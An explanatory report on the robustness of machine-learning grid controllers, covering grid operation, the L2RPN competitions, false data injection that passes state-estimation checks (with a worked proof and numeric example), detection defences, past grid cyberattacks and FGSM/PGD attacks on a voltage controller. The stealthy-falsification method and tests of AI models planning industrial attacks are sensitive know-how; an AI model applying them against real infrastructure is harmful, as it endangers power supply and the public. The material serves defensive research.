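# Robustness of machine-learning controllers in power grids: adversarial inputs, corrupted data, model uncertainty and stress tests

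## What does a machine-learning controller do in a power grid?

A machine-learning controller for a power grid is a program that chooses or recommends actions, such as switching a line or changing a generator's output, using a rule fitted by machine learning. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions on a simulated grid and adjusts its rule according to the results. Interest in these controllers has grown since about 2019, because wind and solar power make flows on the grid harder to predict and because a trained program can choose an action far faster than a full optimisation can. Researchers studying their robustness examine how well they keep working when measurements are false or missing, when someone attacks the lines, or when the real grid differs from the simulated one.

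### The grid and its limits

A transmission grid carries electricity over long distances at 100,000 to 765,000 volts. Transformers then lower the voltage for the distribution grids that serve homes and businesses. Lines, generators and loads (consumers of electricity) connect at substations to heavy conductors called busbars. Everything connected to the same busbar forms one electrical node, or bus.

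*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) explains for newcomers the three constraints that grid operators work within. Generation must match load at every moment, voltage must stay within a safe range, and the current on each line must stay within a thermal limit. Current heats the metal, so an overloaded line sags towards the ground, and the heat can damage cables and transformers. A line's loading is its current divided by its limit, so a loading of 1.08 means the current is 8% above the limit.

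Power spreads over all available paths according to physical laws, so nobody can send it from a chosen generator to a chosen customer. A power flow calculation shows how it spreads for a given pattern of generation, load and connections. When a line drops out, its power moves to the others. A common approximation gives the new flow on a line as its old flow plus a fixed share of what the lost line carried. Suppose a line with a limit of 100 megawatts carries 70, a neighbour carries 80, and the share is one half. If the neighbour fails, the first line must carry 70 + 0.5 × 80 = 110 megawatts. Protection equipment may then disconnect that line too, which pushes its power onto others. This is called a cascading outage, and it can end in a blackout.

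The example also shows why operators look beyond the grid's present state. Both lines were within their limits before the failure, but the grid was not secure. The N-1 criterion requires a grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single component, so operators simulate the losses one by one. TenneT, which operates the Dutch high-voltage grid, runs these simulations around the clock. LF Energy's *Grid Security at Scale* (2026) reports that new software cut calculation times there from minutes to seconds.

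### From the sensor to the control room and back

Instruments in substations measure voltages, currents, power flows and switch positions. A system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) collects these readings every few seconds and sends them to the control centre. The readings contain noise, gaps and small inconsistencies. For instance, two meters at opposite ends of a line rarely match exactly, even after accounting for losses.

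State estimation turns this material into one consistent picture. Its unknowns are the size and the phase angle of the voltage at every bus; once these are known, the grid model yields every flow. Because there are more measurements than unknowns, the estimator can look for the voltages that fit all the readings best. In the standard form it minimises

Σ wᵢ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))²

where zᵢ is a measurement, hᵢ(x) is the value the grid model predicts for it if the voltages are x, and wᵢ is larger for more accurate meters. A reading that remains far from its predicted value is suspect, and the software can discard it. The test is one of consistency, though, and the attack that researchers call false data injection gets past it with falsified readings that agree with one another.

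The estimate goes to the energy management system, the software operators use to run N-1 studies and weigh possible actions. Their commands travel back through SCADA to circuit breakers, transformers and power plants. A learned controller for the transmission grid comes after state estimation, so its input, or observation, is calculated from measurements and a model of the grid, and may differ from the grid's true state.

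### Relieving an overloaded line

In a substation where a generator, a load and three lines, A, B and C, share one busbar, line A might have a loading of 1.08. One remedy is to shift generation. *Power Systems, Flexibility and AI* (Jacquemart, 2026) describes how the French transmission operator RTE does this by lowering output in one zone and raising it in another, so that the total stays the same. This works, but somebody has to pay the producers who change their plans.

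The other remedy is to change the connections, which costs almost nothing. The operator can disconnect a line or split the substation across two busbars. If the operator moves the generator and line B to the second busbar, the generator's power can leave only through line B, and line A carries less. The operator then has to check for side effects, such as an overload on line B. A less obvious risk is that losing line B would now cut off the generator, so fixing the overload may leave the grid less secure than before.

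Finding a good split is hard because a substation with ten connected elements and two busbars has 512 distinct arrangements, and the effects of a split reach across the whole grid. Van der Sar and colleagues note that the full optimisation problem, with all the switching options and the exact alternating-current equations, is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Planners therefore often use a linear approximation, the "DC" power flow, which ignores losses and voltage changes. According to NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation*, a survey of switching tools by the British system operator, this approximation is usually within 1 to 2% of the exact calculation but can be off by as much as 25%.

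### Holding voltages

Voltage control is needed, for example, on a distribution line with many solar panels at its far end. At noon on a sunny day, the panels feed power back towards the substation, which raises the voltage at the far end. The rise is roughly (R·P + X·Q) / V, where R and X are the line's resistance and reactance, P is the active power that the panels feed in, Q is reactive power, and V is the voltage. Reactive power is the part of alternating current's power that swings back and forth without doing net work, but it strongly affects voltage.

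When the voltage at the far end is, say, 6% above nominal and the limit is 5%, the controller's fastest option is to adjust the inverters, the electronic devices that connect the panels to the grid. They can absorb reactive power, which makes Q negative and lowers the voltage. An inverter's capacity limits how much it can absorb. One rated at 10 kilovolt-amperes and delivering 8 kilowatts can absorb up to 6 kilovars, since 8² + 6² = 10². If that is not enough, the controller can switch off capacitor banks, since these raise the voltage, or change the tap of the substation transformer, which alters its voltage ratio. Taps and capacitor switches are mechanical and wear out, so the controller should use them sparingly and leave small, fast corrections to the inverters.

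Large power plants on the transmission grid have traditionally done much of this work. RTE's *R&D Strategic Roadmap 2025-2028* (2025) explains that the growth of small renewable generators on lower-voltage networks is disrupting this arrangement. This growth also multiplies the number of devices that operators or automated controllers must coordinate.

### How reinforcement learning fits a controller

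In reinforcement learning, a controller repeatedly observes its environment, acts on it and receives a reward. For the overloaded line, the observation is a long list of numbers giving the loading of every line, the output of every generator, the demand and the current connections. The action is a switching move, a shift of generation or a decision to do nothing. After each action, the simulated grid advances one step and returns the reward, a number defined by the designer. It might be higher when lines have spare capacity and sharply lower when one overloads.

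The policy is the rule that leads from observation to action, and it is the part that training changes. In modern systems it is a neural network with many adjustable parameters. Training aims at the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and γ a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards a little less weight. The sum over time matters in a grid. A switching move that brings instant relief at noon may leave no good move for the evening peak, and a controller that has practised on thousands of simulated days can, in principle, learn to avoid it.

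Some methods estimate the future reward to expect from each situation or action and correct the estimate after every step. Others adjust the policy directly, making actions that turned out well more likely. AlphaZero, known for mastering board games, combines a neural network with a search through simulated futures. The textbook formulation of all these methods assumes that the controller observes the state of the environment. In a real control room, it observes an estimate of that state, and most of the attacks and faults that researchers study depend on the difference between the two.

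### Grid2Op and the L2RPN competitions

Most of the evidence on learned controllers for transmission grids comes from one simulator, Grid2Op, an open-source package published by RTE that simulates a grid's operation in five-minute steps. In 2019, RTE launched a series of competitions on grid control called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN).

The rules simulate a simplified control room. A line that stays above a loading of 1, its limit, for too many steps in a row disconnects automatically. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a line far above its limit trips at once, and a line or substation that the controller has just switched stays locked for three steps. By default, the controller may change one substation and one line per step. The run ends early if the controller lets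 the grid break apart or disconnects a load or a generator. A scenario is a run with its own demand, generation and outages, and a controller's score depends heavily on how many scenarios it survives.

The competitions grew harder after 2019. That year's grid, which *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) still uses for experiments, has 14 substations, 20 lines and 5 generators, according to the paper, which draws on 1,004 simulated histories of four weeks each. In 2020 the organisers moved to a grid with 36 substations and about 65,000 possible switching actions. Later that year they added an opponent that disconnects lines without warning, and a second contest on a 118-bus grid. The 2021 competition rewarded controllers for calling a human in time. By 2023, according to TU Delft, which hosted that year's contest, each observation contained more than 4,000 values and controllers had more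 than 70,000 actions to choose from; twelve teams made 410 submissions.

Very few of the successful entries are pure machine learning. Since 2019 almost all of them have stayed idle while every line is below some warning level. When a line passes that level, a typical entry's neural network proposes a few actions, and the controller tries each in the simulator and carries out the best. Fixed rules reconnect lost lines. In 2022 an AlphaZero controller won, but the second and third places went to programs without any learning, and the runner-up team had tried reinforcement learning and found that it did no better. The entry of Krame Kadurha and colleagues to the 2026 challenge also has no learned decision rule. A robustness result may therefore reflect the search or the fixed rules rather than the neural network. The simulator trial can rule out poor proposals, but it starts from the controller's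 own observation, so it cannot reveal that the observation is wrong.

Two simplifications limit what the competitions can show. The environment handles voltage control and the balance between generation and load, so L2RPN results are little evidence of how well voltage controllers work. The basic rules also never require the grid to be secure against the next failure. Van der Sar and colleagues call this an N-0 setting. The opponent pushes controllers to act more cautiously, but they only have to survive the attacks that occur, which is a looser standard than N-1.

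### What operators use in late 2026

NESO counted 13 transmission operators that already use software in live operation to search for better switching arrangements, with savings of up to $100 million. Support staff mostly run the calculation and pass on the advice, and the tools are not integrated with SCADA or the energy management system. Only a handful of operators had begun to introduce machine learning, and NESO calls their results promising but early. In the United States, Howland (2026) reports in *FERC approves SPP ‘topology optimization’ plan for cutting grid congestion* that the federal regulator approved a plan by the Southwest Power Pool, and that the neighbouring Midcontinent operator had saved nearly $100 million that year with a similar approach. Switching optimisation does not need machine learning, so these savings are not evidence for learned controllers.

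TenneT comes closest to having a stated use of machine learning for this task. LF Energy lists "ML-driven topology optimisation" among the company's measures against congestion. TenneT staff also co-wrote *GridOptions Tool*, a paper about software that gives operators several different switching strategies to choose from for the following day.

Other grid operators describe AI tools that assist people, often as future plans. RTE plans to move AI assistants for its control rooms from prototype to, at best, industrial-scale demonstration by 2028. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas operator ERCOT, describes the potential of such systems, which it says "can assist" operators with recommendations. PJM runs the largest electricity market in the United States. Its chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), wrote in October 2026 in *First GridAdvance Summit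 Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid." The AI tool that Khan describes as already deployed reviews applications to connect new power plants.

Some grid equipment acts without waiting for a person. Protection relays have always done so, and RTE uses local automation called NAZA to manage congestion in parts of the French grid. Such automation does not have to use machine learning. Less is known about the use of learned controllers outside the large transmission operators, especially for voltage control. Xie writes in *Safety Assurance of AI-Enabled Power Cyber-Physical Systems* that reinforcement-learning agents "now regulate frequency and voltage in real time", but the same review finds that research still relies heavily on offline accuracy and limited simulations. The review is therefore weak evidence that learned controllers routinely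 run such equipment.

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) describes a near-term arrangement in which a dispatcher receives a proposed action with its predicted effect and a level of confidence, then accepts it, asks for more information or looks for an alternative. The paper is part of AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for critical networks, which states that humans remain accountable (AI4REALNET, 2026). In the longer term, the project aims for full AI-based control, which CORDIS, the European Union's research database, lists as the last of three levels, after full human control and a stage in which people and AI learn from each other. A dispatcher can catch a bad recommendation only if the screen shows information the controller did not have. When both rely on the same falsified estimate, the dispatcher may well accept the mistake.

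### Adversarial inputs, corrupted data and model uncertainty

An attacker could alter the measurements so that the controller reads line A's loading as 0.94 instead of 1.08 and stays idle. An observation changed on purpose to provoke a bad choice is called an adversarial input. Researchers give their simulated attackers a perturbation budget, which limits how much, how often or where they may alter the measurements, because an attacker without limits would always win. They also distinguish white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the controller's internal parameters, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker does not.

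If a meter fails and the controller reads zero, the controller may also stay idle, though nobody intended it. Corrupted data of this sort is an ordinary part of grid operation, so Tjhay and colleagues test it separately from calculated attacks, using random gaps and errors. Random faults seldom hit the worst combination of readings, but an attacker searches for it, so a controller can pass thousands of random trials and still fail against a small deliberate change.

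In the third case, the reading is correct and the controller acts, but the move that relieved line A in the simulator fails on the real grid because the real line has a different reactance or a new solar park has changed the flows. This is model uncertainty, the difference between the grid model used in training or testing and the real grid. Better cybersecurity does not reduce it. NESO lists both fragility when the network changes and vulnerability to disturbed data among the general drawbacks of machine learning for switching. An attack that disconnects a line is a separate case because it changes the grid itself, while the measurements may remain accurate.

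Tjhay and colleagues distinguish robustness, the ability to keep performing under these disturbances, from resilience, the ability to recover after performance has dropped. A controller that loses 5% of its reward during a fault and never regains it is fairly robust but not resilient, while one that loses 40% and is back to normal within half an hour is resilient but not very robust. Power engineers also use "resilience" for the grid as a whole, for example after a storm. The grid can recover even if the controller does not, because operators may restore it by hand while the failed controller is still producing bad recommendations.

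## Who could corrupt what the controller reads or sends, and would anyone notice?

An attacker could interfere at any stage between the meters and the equipment that carries out the controller's commands, or tamper with the controller before it goes into service. Xie counts poisoned training data, altered models, late or incomplete measurements and compromised communications among the risks of using AI in grid operation. Each point of attack requires different access, and similar problems can arise at each by accident.

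| Point of corruption | Access an attacker would need | Ordinary fault with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Individual meters, many of them inside guarded substations | A failed, frozen or badly calibrated meter |
| Communications | The link to the control centre, where one intruder can change many readings | Lost, late or repeated messages |
| State estimation | The control centre's software or its grid model | A switch position or line property that nobody updated |
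| Training data | Historical records or the simulator's files, perhaps months before the controller starts work | Old line limits or mislabelled records |
| Stored model | The file that holds the controller's parameters | The wrong version after an update |
| Commands | The link to the equipment, or an operator's workstation | A stuck breaker or a lost command |

### Faults that look like attacks

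The state estimator can discard a single wild reading, such as a zero from a failed meter, if other meters cover the same part of the grid. A single frozen meter is harder to spot because its last reading stays plausible until the flows change. Likewise, a delayed reading conflicts with current ones only if conditions have changed since it was taken.

The check can miss faults that affect all meters together. When a whole data feed freezes, the old readings still agree with one another, so the operator has to look at the time stamps or notice that the numbers have stopped fluctuating. A conversion error that multiplies every power reading by 0.9 also preserves the agreement, at least in the linear approximation of the grid. A line with a loading of 1.08 then appears to be at 0.97, so the controller does not act.

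Data poisoning means corrupting the material a controller learns from. Suppose someone raises the limit of line A in the simulator's files from 100 to 115 megawatts. During training, a flow of 108 megawatts brings no penalty, so the controller learns to leave such flows alone. In operation, it does nothing while line A overheats, even if every measurement is correct. An outdated limit that nobody corrected would cause the same failure.

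Altering the stored model is more direct than poisoning its training data, and easier for a defender to detect. A cryptographic checksum shows whether the model file has changed since training, but it cannot detect poisoned training data, because the file has not changed since training produced it.

Command tampering changes the controller's orders on their way to the equipment. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (Algikar, Fenu and colleagues, 2026) models this for a virtual power plant, a fleet of small units such as solar panels and batteries that a company runs as one plant. The simulated attacker either falsifies voltage readings or changes power settings on the way to the units. For example, a controller might order an inverter to absorb 4 kilovars to lower a high voltage, but the inverter receives an order to absorb none.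 The voltage stays high, and the controller may keep ordering more absorption because it receives the voltage reading but not a record of the order that reached the inverter.

### Why consistent false readings pass the standard check

The linear approximation of the grid makes it possible to work out exactly which falsifications get past the state estimator. It describes the measurements as

z = Hx + e

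where z is the list of readings, x the unknown state of the grid (here the voltage angles), and e the meter noise. H is a matrix, a table of numbers that gives the readings to expect for any state. It depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties. The estimate that fits the readings best is

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W contains the weights for the accuracy of each meter. The residual, z − Hx̂, is the part of the readings that the estimate cannot explain. The standard check squares the residuals, weights them and adds them up, then raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold. Operators choose the threshold so that noise alone exceeds it only in, say, 5% of cases.

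Now suppose an attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is any list of numbers. Putting Hc into the formula for the estimate adds (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWHc, which is simply c. The new estimate is therefore x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This is the old residual, so if the true readings passed the check, the false ones pass too. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) proved this for any check based only on the residual in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*. The false readings pass because Hc is exactly the change the meters would show if the state of the grid had really moved by c.

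For example, suppose two identical parallel lines each carry x megawatts, with one meter on each line and a third measuring the total, so H = (1, 1, 2). Readings of 10, 10 and 20 give an estimate of 10, and all the residuals are zero. If an attacker changes the readings to 11, 11 and 22, the estimate rises to 11 and the residuals are still zero. If the attacker changes only the first reading to 11, the estimate is (11 + 10 + 2 × 20) / 6, or about 10.17. The residuals are about 0.83, −0.17 and −0.33, and their squares add up to about 0.83.

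Whether that sets off the alarm depends on the noise. With three readings and one unknown, the 5% threshold for the weighted sum is 5.99. If the meters have a standard error of 0.3 megawatts, the weighted sum is 0.83 / 0.3², or about 9.3, and the alarm goes off. With a standard error of 0.5, the sum is 3.3 and the inconsistent falsification passes as noise. The attacker gains little, though, because the estimate has moved by just 0.17. Liu, Ning and Reiter also analyse attackers who combine the two methods, using the tolerance for noise to increase the effect of a consistent falsification.

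### What the attacker must know and reach

The proof assumes that the attacker knows H and can change every reading whose entry in Hc is not zero, and neither is easy. H changes whenever operators take a line out for maintenance or rearrange a substation, and normally only the control centre has the current version. A learned controller that rearranges substations would change H more often, so an attacker's copy would go out of date sooner.

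However, an attacker may need to corrupt only a few meters, because each reading depends only on nearby parts of the grid. In simulations on a standard test grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, Liu, Ning and Reiter found that 10 meters were enough in most cases to give one voltage angle a chosen false value. Four were enough if the attacker did not need to choose the error.

Protecting meters makes the attack harder, and in the example securing the first meter is enough to prevent it. The first entry of Hc is c, so if the attacker cannot change that reading, c must be zero. For larger grids, Liu, Ning and Reiter proved that an attack always exists if the attacker controls more than m − n meters, where m is the number of meters and n the number of unknowns. The operator must therefore protect at least n meters whose readings together determine the whole state. On the 300-bus grid, that minimum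 is about 300 meters. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) points out that upgrades such as encryption make this expensive.

Real power flow is also nonlinear. If h stands for the exact equations, the attacker must add

h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂)

to the readings, and this depends on the present state of the grid as well as on c. For instance, if a reading equals the square of x, moving x up by 1 requires an addition of 21 when x is 10 but only 11 when x is 5. An attacker who uses the linear formula anyway leaves a residual, which generally grows with the size of the falsification. The nonlinear equations thus demand more knowledge from the attacker, but they do not rule the attack out.

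An attacker's knowledge of the learned controller matters as well as their knowledge of the grid. A white-box attacker, who knows the controller's neural network, can calculate which small change in the observation will most affect its choice. A black-box attacker has to learn from the controller's responses or practise on a substitute. A former employee of the software supplier might know the neural network but not today's switch positions, while the reverse might be true of an intruder in the control centre.

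Researchers make very different assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do. Chen and colleagues study neural networks that detect false data, and give their attacker full knowledge of the network to examine the worst case. In *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026), the attacker has no grid model, only old measurements and the ability to replace new ones on their way to the control centre. White-box access to a controller is a strong assumption, because someone who can read its parameters may also be able to overwrite them, and would then not need carefully falsified readings.

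A perturbation budget can limit how many readings change, how far any single reading moves, or the overall size of the change, usually measured as the square root of the summed squares. The change (1, 1, 2) from the example affects three readings, moves none by more than 2, and has an overall size of about 2.45. Liu, Ning and Reiter limit the number of meters an attacker can corrupt. *ROAM* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026) limits how far frequency and power readings can move in one time step, so the attacker has to push the grid towards danger gradually, which gives defenders time to react.

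The choice of budget matters when comparing results, because a controller can be robust under one budget and fail under another. A limit on size alone lets the attacker alter every meter in the grid, which few real intruders could do, while a limit on only the number of meters allows enormous changes to a few of them.

### Detecting what the standard check misses

Moving target defence can catch consistent false readings by making the attacker's knowledge out of date. Grid operators can install devices that adjust a line's reactance, which changes H. Suppose the operator lowers the reactance of the second line in the example so that it carries 1.2 times as much as the first. The matrix is now (1, 1.2, 2.2), and an attacker who still adds 1, 1 and 2 leaves a residual. But the square of the residual is only about 0.016, which would be too small to distinguish from noise, so the operator has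 to change the reactance a lot or find a more sensitive detector.

Chen and colleagues simulated both defences on grids of 14, 30 and 118 buses. With small changes in line reactance, the standard check detected only 2 to 9% of attacks. On the 14-bus grid, larger changes raised this to over 99% but increased operating costs by 1.6%, because power no longer flowed in the cheapest way. A pool of ten differently trained neural networks that voted on each set of readings detected up to 94.2% of attacks without any change in reactance. Combining such a pool with small changes in reactance detected over 99% and increased operating costs by 0.1%.

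Four fixed defences caught none of the attacks, even though two of them were trained on simulated attacks (adversarial training). Part of the gap between fixed and moving defences comes from the assumption that the attacker knew the current settings of the fixed detectors but only the previous settings of the moving ones. The moving defences therefore keep their advantage only while operators change the settings faster than an attacker can learn them. Chen and colleagues cite earlier estimates that a change every few hours is enough. Each change in reactance also takes the grid further from the one on which a learned controller was trained.

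Haider and colleagues' system, ROAM, swaps the identities of some sensors without altering the lines. The swap happens before the data travels to the control centre, where software restores the identities. An attacker on the link no longer knows which reading belongs to which meter. In the example, the additions of 1, 1 and 2 might end up as 2, 1 and 1, which leaves a squared residual of about 1.83, more than a hundred times the residual left by the change in reactance.

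ROAM uses reinforcement learning to decide how many sensors to relabel and which ones. In simulations, it kept stealthy attacks below 3% and the detection rate above 93%. The results were almost as good against an attacker that observed the defence and adapted to it. But if an attacker obtains the secret key and ROAM relabels only a few sensors, more stealthy attacks can succeed than with no defence, because the restoring step moves the false values back to the attacker's targets.

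Attackers who have no grid model leave a different trace. Liu, Wu and Liu examined three published methods in which a neural network learns from old measurements to produce a complete set of false ones. The network is trained to minimise its squared error, which it does best by predicting the average reading for each situation. These averages leave out most of the unpredictable meter noise, so the false readings fit the grid model too well. On a 14-bus grid, the weighted sum of squared residuals was typically about 40 for true readings and between 2 and 10 for the three kinds of false readings. The standard check raised an alarm at 57.

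Liu, Wu and Liu therefore added an alarm for sums that are too low. This two-sided test caught 89 to 99% of the attacks on grids of 14 and 118 buses, whereas the standard check caught at most 5%. The two-sided test's detection rate fell to 70 to 88% when the noise was correlated or did not follow a bell curve. Stopping the neural network's training early, while its errors still resembled noise, did not help the attacker much. When at least 94% of attacks got past the standard check, the two-sided test still caught at least 73%.

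The two-sided test also helps to tell attacks from faults, since a broken sensor usually raises the sum. It cannot detect a falsification of the form Hc, which keeps the original noise and so the original residual. Liu, Wu and Liu did not test attackers who know about the low alarm and put noise back in. The test also flagged about 4% of normal data, which would mean nearly 60 false alarms a day at one estimate per minute. Operators would have to lower that rate or wait for several alarms in a row before acting.

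Algikar and colleagues use a secret signal to detect tampered commands. The company running a virtual power plant slightly varies the output of some units in a pattern that only it knows, then looks for matching voltage changes at other units. If the pattern is missing, the readings may be false or the commands may not have arrived. The company can learn the normal response from experience, so it does not need a model of the local grid. Late or lost messages can also erase the pattern, so a missing pattern alone does not prove an attack.

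Experienced operators are another safeguard, and Liu, Ning and Reiter expected them to notice some of the anomalies. A controller that acts without waiting for a person removes this safeguard.

### Attacks on real grids

Documented attacks on grids have been cruder than these models. On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the US government's account, cites company staff who said outsiders operated circuit breakers remotely. The attackers tampered with commands, so they did not need to falsify measurements. The cuts lasted less than ten hours and were the first publicly attributed to a cyberattack, according to the Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016).

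In December 2016, the Ukrainian transmission operator Ukrenergo lost control of a substation near Kyiv to malicious software called Industroyer. The *Precursor Analysis Report* on the attack describes power cuts of over an hour in the city and its region. CCDCOE's online entry *Industroyer* puts the lost power at a fifth of Kyiv's consumption.

The attack on Poland on 29 December 2025 affected many more sites but did not cut off power to customers. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national response team, the attackers damaged control and communication equipment at more than 30 wind and solar farms. Distribution operators could no longer communicate with the farms or control them remotely, but the farms kept producing electricity. The Polish grid stayed stable, and CERT Polska says it would have stayed stable even if all the affected farms had stopped.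 CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes another attack that month, on a heat and power plant serving 50,000 residents. That attack briefly shut down a steam turbine but did not interrupt the heating.

A learned controller in charge of the Polish farms would have faced missing readings and commands that never arrived. Stress tests with long data gaps and unresponsive equipment therefore resemble this attack more closely than tests with small, calculated falsifications. However, the public record may underrepresent successful false data injections, because they could be mistaken for operator error and are harder to notice than a blackout.

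No known incident has hit a learned controller. CERT Polska lists only conventional equipment, such as protection relays and the units that let operators control a substation remotely, and the accounts of the Ukrainian attacks do not mention machine learning. This is only weak evidence that learned controllers are hard to attack, because few transmission operators had begun to use them.

AI is making industrial equipment easier to attack. In August 2026, US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a device common in critical infrastructure, as Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*. Security specialists told Sabin that AI reduces the time and expertise needed to exploit existing weaknesses. The article also cites a newspaper report that Iran-backed hackers had forced a British power plant to shut down for four days, without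 affecting the wider supply, but it offers no evidence that AI was involved.

Two months later, *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) described tests by the cybersecurity company Frenos of how well ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems. Three of the models produced a complete plan in about 90% of attempts, while the best American model with downloadable weights did so in 5.2%. Frenos did not name the models. It gave them information about the targets and asked only for plans, so these percentages don't measure how often real attacks would succeed. To inject false data, an attacker with a plan also needs control of the right meters and either the current grid model or a long record of past measurements. AI removes these obstacles only if it also helps the attacker break in and obtain that control and information.

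## How badly do falsified measurements mislead a learned controller?

An attacker who can change some of a controller's readings must still find changes that cause a bad action. This is often easy with neural networks, and the changes can be small. The damage depends on how the attacker searches for these changes, how much they can alter the readings, and whether the controller was trained against such attacks.

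### Why many small changes can flip a decision

A controller that chooses between actions usually gives each one a score and takes the highest. Suppose a simple voltage controller can either absorb reactive power or stay idle, and absorbing leads by 0.08. Three inputs determine this lead, with weights of 0.4, −0.3 and 0.2, so raising the first input by 0.1 increases the lead by 0.04. An attacker who wants the controller to stay idle lowers the first input, raises the second and lowers the third. If each input moves by ε, the lead shrinks by

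(0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2)ε = 0.9ε

and disappears when ε reaches 0.08 / 0.9, or about 0.089. An attacker who could change only the first input would have to move it by 0.2.

With more inputs, smaller changes are enough. If 100 inputs had weights of 0.3, positive or negative, moving each by 0.0027 in the right direction would erase the lead. Random errors of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically shift the lead by about 0.008, a tenth of what the attacker needs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this argument to explain why tiny changes to an image can fool a neural network. They also found that training on handwritten digits with random noise added gave little protection. Those networks still misread 86 to 90% of adversarial images, about as many as a network without such training. Training on adversarial images reduced that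 error rate to 17.9%.

But neural networks are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a network's output bends more often along the direction of an attack than along random directions. The linear example shows how small changes add up, but we therefore cannot use it to predict how large a change a real network will withstand.

### One step or many

For a neural network, the attacker replaces the fixed weights with a gradient, which gives the effect of a slight increase in each input on some quantity J. The attacker chooses J to express the aim of the attack, for example how strongly the controller favours a harmful action. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every input by the full perturbation budget δ in the direction that raises J:

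s_adv = s + δ · sign(∇J(s))

Here s is the true observation and ∇J(s) is the gradient at that point. In the linear example, this produces exactly the changes described above. In a neural network, the gradient may change between the true observation and the falsified one. If raising a voltage reading increases J only up to a change of 0.04 and lowers it after that, an FGSM attack with a budget of 0.1 overshoots that point.

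Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

sₖ₊₁ = Π(sₖ + α · sign(∇J(sₖ)))

where α is the size of a step and Π returns any reading that has left the permitted range to the edge of that range. In the same example, PGD would climb to a change of about 0.04 and stay there. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD on several images from 100,000 random starting points each. For any one image, the attacks all ended up about equally strong. Mądry and colleagues therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. Their evidence comes from single images, though, and a controller makes a whole series of decisions.

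### When only the observation is false

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, extended the standard model of reinforcement learning to cover falsified observations. At each step, the attacker replaces the true state s with a false observation ŝ from B(s), the set that the perturbation budget allows. The controller chooses its action based on ŝ, but the environment's next state depends on that action and the true state s.

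Suppose the voltage at a bus is 6% above nominal, but an attacker makes the controller read it as 4% below. The controller raises the voltage to, say, 8% above nominal, and the attacker falsifies the next reading in the same way. Each false reading stays within the limit on how much the attacker can alter it, but the controller's wrong corrections add up in the real grid.

For a fixed policy π, the worst result that an attacker can force from state s satisfies

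V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

where π(a|ŝ) is the probability that the controller takes action a after observing ŝ, p(s′|s,a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and R is the reward. The false observation appears only in π, because it affects nothing except the choice of action. The term γV(s′) means that the best attacker plans ahead and may give up some damage now to cause more later. Zhang and colleagues also proved that there may be no policy that is best in every state once an attacker is present. Protecting the controller in one state can make it perform worse in another.

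A controller can have this weakness even without a neural network. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) computed the exact best policy for a simple board game without using one. An attacker who shifted the observed position by one square could make the player step into a trap repeatedly. A policy that used earlier observations as well as the latest one avoided almost all of the damage. Earlier readings could also help a voltage controller, because a sudden 10% drop in one reading looks suspicious if no load or device has changed.

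### An attack on voltage control

Chung and Zhang's *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) contains the most detailed published test of FGSM and PGD on a grid controller. They simulated a standard 123-bus distribution network with 20 added solar plants. Once an hour, the controller sets the plants' inverters, the capacitor banks, the transformer taps and the batteries. It observes the voltage at every bus, the batteries' charge and the previous settings of the other devices. A neural network estimates the future reward of each possible action, known as its Q-value, and the controller takes the action with the highest estimate. The reward consists of penalties for voltage deviations, device switching and power losses, so it is always negative.

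The simulated attacker knows the whole neural network but can change only the voltage readings, each by up to 0.1 per unit, or 10% of the nominal voltage. The attacker uses the quantity J to steer the controller towards the action with the lowest Q-value. PGD starts from a random point within the 0.1 limit and takes 20 steps of 0.0125. The test covered 50 simulated days, or 1,200 hourly decisions, based on three daily load profiles not used in training.

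Without an attack, the controller allowed 650 voltage violations, or about one every two hours. Chung and Zhang define a violation as a voltage more than 5% from nominal. FGSM raised the number to 3,000, and PGD raised it to 5,437, or about four and a half per hour. PGD also made smaller changes to the readings, moving 43.9% of them by the maximum allowed, compared with 92.1% for FGSM. This fits the idea that a single large step, as in FGSM, often overshoots.

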